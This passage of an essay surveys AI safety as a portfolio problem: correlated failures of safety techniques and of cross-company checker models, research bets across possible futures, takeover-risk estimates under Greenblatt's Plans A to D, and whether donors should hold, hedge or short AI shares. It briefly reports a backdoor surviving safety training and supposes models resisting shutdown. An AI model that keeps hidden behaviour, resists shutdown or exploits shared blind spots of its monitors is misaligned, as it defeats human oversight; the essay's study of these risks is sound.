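The table records two researchers' judgement, not measurements of how often techniques fail together. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, and some conditions may be far more likely than others. Dung and Mai do cite a little experimental evidence. In a 2024 study, researchers planted a hidden bad behaviour in a model, and three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it.

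They also left out monitoring, testing and regulation. Because these work so differently from training, they may be better additions than an eighth training technique.

### Different developers, same mistakes

Developers can use one AI model to check another's work, but research so far suggests that a checker from a different company is only a partly independent safeguard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that models from different leading laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

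Their own study covers 38 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ten sets of test questions. They scored each pair of models on how often both gave the same wrong answer. A pair scores 0 if this happened as often as chance would produce, given how often each model errs and how tempting each wrong answer is. The maximum score is 1.

To see whether some pairs were safer than others, they measured how alike the models' writing was. They compressed pairs of answers to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a pun, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. The most similar pairs of models had an average score of 0.167 on the test questions, compared with 0.086 for the most different pairs.

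Suppose one model checks another, and each gets 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1 percent of the time. With a score of 0.167, both would be wrong about 3.5 percent of the time, and with 0.086, about 2.4 percent. So picking a very different model as the checker would help, but both would still be wrong more than twice as often as if their errors were independent.

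Picking models whose answers differ in meaning wouldn't have helped. The average score was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. So a developer can't tell how independent a checker is from knowing which company made it or whether it expresses different opinions.

Wrong answers on exam questions are only indirect evidence about safety failures, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a team of dissimilar models works better. Still, multiplying two models' error rates probably underestimates the chance that both fail.

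### Research bets and different futures

Research projects can also fail for a shared reason, usually an assumption they all depend on. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that future AI will resemble today's models, and three projects each have an independent 50 percent chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 52.5 percent.

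Replacing one of them with a project that has a 30 percent chance of working if future AI turns out to be different, and no chance otherwise, raises the chance of at least one success to 57 percent. The new project's overall chance of success is 12 percent, against 30 percent for the one it replaced, but it can succeed in a case where the others can't.

Krakovna (2017) made this argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, when the field was much smaller. She valued the controversial work of MIRI, a research institute that tended to work from first principles, because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also suggested that funders screen proposals for quality and then choose among them by lottery.

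If one of several safeguards works, it gives protection even if nobody knows which one it is, but when one of several research projects produces a method that works, somebody must still recognise the method and use it. Some of the budget should therefore go to testing the results. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For instance, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a kind of training designed to avoid that.

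Cotton-Barratt (2017) applied the portfolio idea to when transformative AI might arrive. In a talk to effective altruists, he described four scenarios: within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, and after more than 60. If AI is close, only people who already have influence or the right skills can do much. With 20 years to prepare, others have time to train and build new fields of research.

He argued that most projects should focus on one main scenario, because work chosen to be fairly useful in every scenario would miss the best opportunities. He thought the community as a whole should spread its effort according to how likely each scenario is, how much a year's work would change its outcome, and how fast the returns fall. His shortest scenario ended in 2027. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one prominent group of forecasters now expects superintelligence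 to take off around 2030 by default, so projects that need 25 years are now much harder to justify.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the easy case, existing methods are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the middle case, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the hard case, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so the company's job is to prove this and help persuade the world not to build it. Anthropic aimed most of its effort at the middle case, because safety research could affect the outcome most in that case.

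Suppose the easy case has a 30 percent chance, the middle case 50 percent and the hard case 20 percent. Safety spending changes nothing in the easy case, so none should go there, even though that case is more likely than the hard one. In the other two, the benefit rises with the square root of spending. If the same budget would do equal good in both, about 86 percent of the money should go to the middle case. If it would do twice as much good in the hard case, perhaps because few people work on it, the middle case's share falls to 61 percent.

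This comparison overlooks the serious problem that a bet on one case can do harm in another. Buying shares in a second company doesn't damage the first, but a developer that builds powerful models to study them may help in the middling case and bring disaster closer in the hard one. Anthropic admits that the hard case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist, so the developer may not learn in time that it should stop. Better ways to assess a model's safety are among the few investments that help in all three cases.

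### Plans A to D

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides the future by how hard the world is trying. His four plans also appear in *AI 2040*, a scenario he wrote with the AI Futures Project and others:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance.
- Plan B: the United States tries to sabotage rival projects to gain time.
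- Plan C: a responsible company is ahead and uses most of its lead for safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* puts that lead at 1 to 12 months.
- Plan D: companies race, and perhaps ten people inside each one try to put safety measures in place.

Greenblatt originally estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports the scenario's estimates that Plan A has a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and Plan D a 25 to 50 percent chance.

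These guesses allow a rough comparison of political and technical work. If the plan itself causes the difference in risk, political work that moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.26 points. Technical work that is useful only under Plan D would have to lower the risk under that plan by between 0.5 and 1 point to have the same effect. Under the original 7 percent estimate, the political work would have lowered the overall risk by almost 50 percent more, so even its supporters should treat the comparison as uncertain.

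The plans also affect which methods anyone can use. Under Plan D, a safety measure has to be quick and need few resources, and most of the low-resource techniques in Dung and Mai's comparison have the same weaknesses. A funder who expects Plan D should therefore look especially hard for low-resource methods that fail in different ways, such as representation engineering.

### When spreading finishes nothing

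Some research projects produce nothing until they are complete, and a new organisation may need a minimum sum before it can do anything useful. A funder with 100 units could finish three projects that cost 30 each, but would finish none by giving 20 units to each of five.

Whole brain emulation is an extreme example. It would run a copy of a human mind on computers, so people could work at the speed of AI instead of having to trust AI. The *Distillation* relays a very uncertain guess that this might take 3 to 5 years, with the help of powerful AI and up to trillions of dollars. The project would be almost hopeless under Plan C. A small funder could sensibly fund a feasibility study, but it wouldn't make sense to fund a thousandth of the project itself.

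Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods, including debate, work only on large models, and that the worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Ten small teams without access to such systems can't replace one team with access. This supports concentrating compute and access in one team, but that team can still try several methods.

*The current bottleneck is political will* argues for concentrating on persuasion rather than new ideas, because companies and governments already neglect well-known measures. In SaferAI's ratings, the best company scores 35 percent, while one that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 percent. US work on AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher.

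The author discloses running an organisation that does this kind of advocacy. The ratings support the claim that companies could do much more with existing methods, but they don't show that more advocates would make them do it. The post itself cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes only slightly. The author responds that officials need to hear the same warning from several independent sources, so funders shouldn't reject a group because another already does similar work.

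Political will could also make it easier to use a wider range of technical safety methods. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the weaknesses that the usual techniques share, but developers are unlikely to use them unless someone else pays or a government requires it.

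## Should people who fear AI own AI shares?

Donors usually invest their money before they give it away. A donor who fears AI could refuse to own shares in AI companies, or could buy more of them to be richer if AI advances quickly. A household might buy the same shares to offset income it expects to lose to AI. The household usually has the better case for buying, because many AI safety donors already have much of their wealth in AI, and buying more would give them a larger stake in companies they may want to slow down.

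### Profits when the problem gets worse

Mission hedging is a strategy in which donors hold assets that gain value when the problem they work on gets worse. Roth Tran (2017) first modeled it in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* Foundations usually either refuse to own companies they object to or ignore the objection and invest for profit. Roth Tran considers a third option, which is to own more of these companies than an ordinary investor would.

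AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of an anti-smoking foundation that buys tobacco shares. If a tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, its shares rise and the foundation has more money to respond. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses money that it no longer needs.

Mission hedging helps only if AI shares rise while there is still time to spend the gains on prevention, since nobody could use the money after extinction.

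Suppose a small donor plans to fund AI safety in a few years. AI progress until then is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a dollar of safety funding does twice as much good if progress is fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on AI shares | +40% | −30% | +5% |
| Return on an ordinary fund | +8% | +8% | +8% |
| Good done by a dollar | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A dollar put into the ordinary fund does 1.08 × 1.5 = 1.62 units of good on average. A dollar put into AI shares does 0.5 × 2 × 1.40 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.70 = 1.75 units. The AI shares do 8 percent more good, although they earn less on average.

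By Roth Tran's condition, moving a dollar from the fund to AI shares is worthwhile when

Cov(*u*, *r*ₐ − *r*ₒ) > average *u* × (average *r*ₒ − average *r*ₐ),

where *u* is the good done by an extra dollar, *r*ₐ is the return on AI shares and *r*ₒ is the return on the ordinary fund. The covariance on the left is larger when AI shares do best in the cases where money is most useful. The right side is the cost of their lower average return. Here the two sides are 0.175 and 0.045. With these returns, AI shares are the better choice if a dollar does at least 19 percent more good when progress is fast.

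Roth Tran gives two reasons why money might do more good as a problem grows. First, each additional harm may be worse than the one before, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Second, a programme may remove a fixed share of the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit, for example, helps more people when there are more smokers.

It is less clear that money does more good when AI progress is fast. Safety research might be more valuable then, because other researchers would have less time to find the same ideas. But there might be too little time to turn money into research. If a dollar did half as much good under fast progress as under slow progress, the ordinary fund would do 0.81 units of good and AI shares only 0.70.

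### A diversified portfolio is hard to beat

A 2022 calculation of mission hedging for AI safety donors used estimates from market data. In it, the donor sells a little of an existing holding, such as shares in one large company, and buys either AI shares or a diversified portfolio.

The AI shares return 7 percent a year on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly changes) of 25 percent. A portfolio of shares and bonds from around the world returns only 5 percent, but its volatility is 9 percent, so the donor can borrow to buy more of it. Borrowing at 2 percent interest and holding a larger proportion of shares raises the return to about 12 percent, with a volatility of 30 percent. AI shares would have to beat their average by five percentage points to match that return.

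Whether they can make up for this depends on how unevenly AI progresses and how closely the shares follow it. Estimates of the volatility of AI progress ranged from about 4 to 20 percent, depending on whether they came from company revenues, test scores or forecasts. The correlation between AI progress and a simple basket of AI shares was about 0.3 at best, where 1 would mean they always moved together. The calculation used 0.5 as a rough upper limit for a better basket.

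| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat the world portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation |

Hedging therefore usually did worse than the alternatives. Even on optimistic assumptions, it did worse than a portfolio of investment styles that have done well in the past, with an expected return of 9 percent before borrowing. The author thought there was a 70 percent chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into a mission hedge.

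The result reverses for most reasonable inputs if the donor can't borrow, because the diversified portfolio then loses its main advantage. This exception may cover many donors, because a diversified portfolio with a volatility of 30 percent would have lost about 85 percent of its value in the Great Depression, and few foundation boards would accept such a loss.

AI shares can also be the better choice if they earn more than investors expect. One extra percentage point of return a year is enough to make them better than the world portfolio when AI progress has a volatility of 10 percent and the correlation is 0.2. But a donor who buys them for this reason is betting that investors underestimate AI, which anyone might do for profit.

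The correlation may have risen since the data ended in 2021, when AI was a small part of the largest technology companies' business. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest in the United States spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

But there is also evidence that AI shares follow AI progress only loosely. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Apart from brief periods, the chipmaker Nvidia's share price moved no more than usual around those dates. Releases are only one kind of news about AI, so this doesn't rule out a closer link over several years.

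### Insurance for people who could lose their income

A household needs AI shares to rise when its own income falls, even if they don't track technical progress. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear a singularity, meaning here a sudden jump in AI productivity that enriches the economy but leaves the typical household poorer. AI agents wrote the main text, including the proofs, from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen wrote the preface and corrected a handful of errors by hand.

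In the baseline, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With a relative risk aversion of 4, the household then values an extra dollar about three times as much as before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times theirs.

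The table shows what investors would pay for each dollar of yearly dividends before a singularity.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio | Ratio if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.4 | $9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | $15.5 | $11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | $26.5 | $13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares with the same current dividends. If a singularity left the household's consumption unchanged, AI shares would still cost about 1.2 times as much because their dividends would grow faster. Households pay the rest of the difference for insurance against a singularity that lowers their consumption.

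That insurance costs the household about half its dividends in ordinary years, in return for about a third more in the bad case, a singularity. At these prices, $100 of AI shares pays about $3.80 in an ordinary year, and $100 of other shares pays about $7.50. After a singularity, the AI shares would pay about $12 a year and the others about $9.

The protection is also partial, because much of the gain from AI goes to founders, early investors and owners of companies that don't exist yet. If households could buy a share of all these gains, most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear. A stock-market listing by a private AI company would help, but households still couldn't buy shares in companies that haven't been founded. Extinction risk weakens the motive further, as the last column shows.

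Chen compares the model with the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 index of large American companies since 2015. The gap fits the model, but faster profit growth at technology companies could also explain it.

Under the paper's Proposition 3, households may block AI development when they can't insure against losing from it, even if the winners gain more than the losers lose. Chen says in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. In the proof, extinction has a utility of zero while every level of consumption has a negative utility, so the household would count extinction as an improvement. The corrected version plausibly explains why some people might want to slow AI even if they don't expect it to kill anyone.

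Households without savings can't buy this insurance, and taxes could protect them better. Suppose a singularity makes the economy ten times as rich but cuts a household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so that the household's consumption halves. In Chen's example, a 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would instead leave the household 3.5 times as rich as before, even if 27 percent of the revenue were wasted.

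AI shares are a better hedge for a translator than for an engineer at an AI company, whose salary and savings could fall together. Many savers also own more of them than they realise. In 2024 seven technology companies made up about 30 percent of the S&P 500, so a fund that tracks the index already provides some of this hedge.

### Betting on a fall

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about existential risk to short the market, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. He argues that for someone with these beliefs, shorting is a hedge rather than a gamble.

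The better argument against shorting AI shares is that AI might be extremely profitable until shortly before a catastrophe. A short seller would then lose money for years and could go bankrupt before being proved right. A common but weaker argument is that a payout after extinction is worthless. This is true of a sudden catastrophe, but in a slower one, share prices might fall while people could still use the money.

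It is hard to profit from a correct forecast of a crash without knowing when the crash will come. One fund that gains when investors expect bigger market swings lost about 90 percent of its value in roughly five years. The Covid crash only returned it to its level of about three and a half years earlier.

For most AI safety donors, shorting AI shares is the opposite of mission hedging, because it makes money when AI disappoints investors and the danger is probably less urgent. But a donor who thinks humanity can survive only if AI progress stalls has a reason to short them, since their money could help only in that case.

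Interest rates might offer a bet that pays before a catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people have less reason to save if they expect either to be much richer or to be dead. Borrowers must then offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

*r* = ρ + *h* + γ × *g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, γ is relative risk aversion and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. At γ = 2, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent adds 16 points to the interest rate. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds one point. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so someone who expects either outcome before other investors do could short long-term bonds.

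Chow and his co-authors think share prices are much harder to interpret. Faster growth may raise future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low 30- to 50-year real interest rates meant either that powerful AI was a long way off or that markets were badly underestimating it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that many estimates of the underlying US real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. AI is only one of several possible causes, and the rise is far smaller than 10 percent growth would imply.

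Bonds have moved against this bet around news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US interest rates fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. This is a strange reaction to news of faster progress, because in a simple model like the one above, it implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points.

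A better explanation may be that investors expect the gains to be unequal. If AI makes owners of risky assets richer and wage earners poorer, the wage earners may want more safe savings, which pushes interest rates down. In a model of this by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

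A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had found the reverse, that one-year interest rates could rise from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent if households expected their wealth to determine how much AI labour they would control. Someone who shorts bonds because they expect powerful AI is therefore also betting on who will benefit from it, and could lose money even if they are right about the technology.

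### What a donor's AI shares put at risk

A donor who owns AI shares loses money if governments slow AI down. Holding the shares in a charitable fund removes the personal profit, but the donor may still hope to have a billion dollars to give away. Roth Tran notes a similar problem among a foundation's staff. Their salaries come from the foundation's investments, so they might fight a company less hard when the foundation depends on that company's shares.

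In the two-case example, investing in AI shares did 8 percent more good than investing in the ordinary fund, so a conflict of interest that made the donor's grants 8 percent less useful would cancel the gain. Such a loss seems quite possible for a funder who pays for political advocacy or independent tests of AI companies, because a single biased decision could affect the whole programme. It is less likely for a donor who supports only technical research and lets others choose the projects.

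Roth Tran suggests that a foundation could invest in a related business instead, such as a medical device company whose sales rise with smoking. The equivalent for AI might be a chipmaker or an electricity supplier. But a pause in AI development would hurt those companies too, so the donor would still have a financial reason to oppose one.

Another objection is that buying AI shares makes it cheaper for AI companies to raise money. This objection is weak when a small donor buys existing shares, because the payment goes to the previous owner. Roth Tran cites a model in which avoiding a polluting company makes it clean up only if environmentally minded investors account for at least a fifth of all investment in it. Studies of the campaign to divest from companies operating in apartheid South Africa gave mixed results. The objection is much stronger when a donor buys new shares directly from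 an AI laboratory, which can spend the money on more capable models.

The last danger is that AI shares crash while AI progress is still fast, which can happen because companies have spent too much or investors have become nervous. A crash that came with slower progress would do limited harm, since there would be more time for safety work. Nvidia's shares fell by about 60 percent during 2022, a year that ended with the release of ChatGPT. In the two-case example, the ordinary fund is the better choice if there is more than a 19 percent chance that AI shares lose 30 percent even though progress is fast.

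Safety funding already depends heavily on AI shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. A small donor who wants the whole field to have enough money after a crash should therefore probably hold a smaller proportion of AI shares than an index fund does. Large funders could gradually sell some of their AI shares and set aside the money for several years of grants, so that the research groups they support don't have to lay off staff when the market falls.
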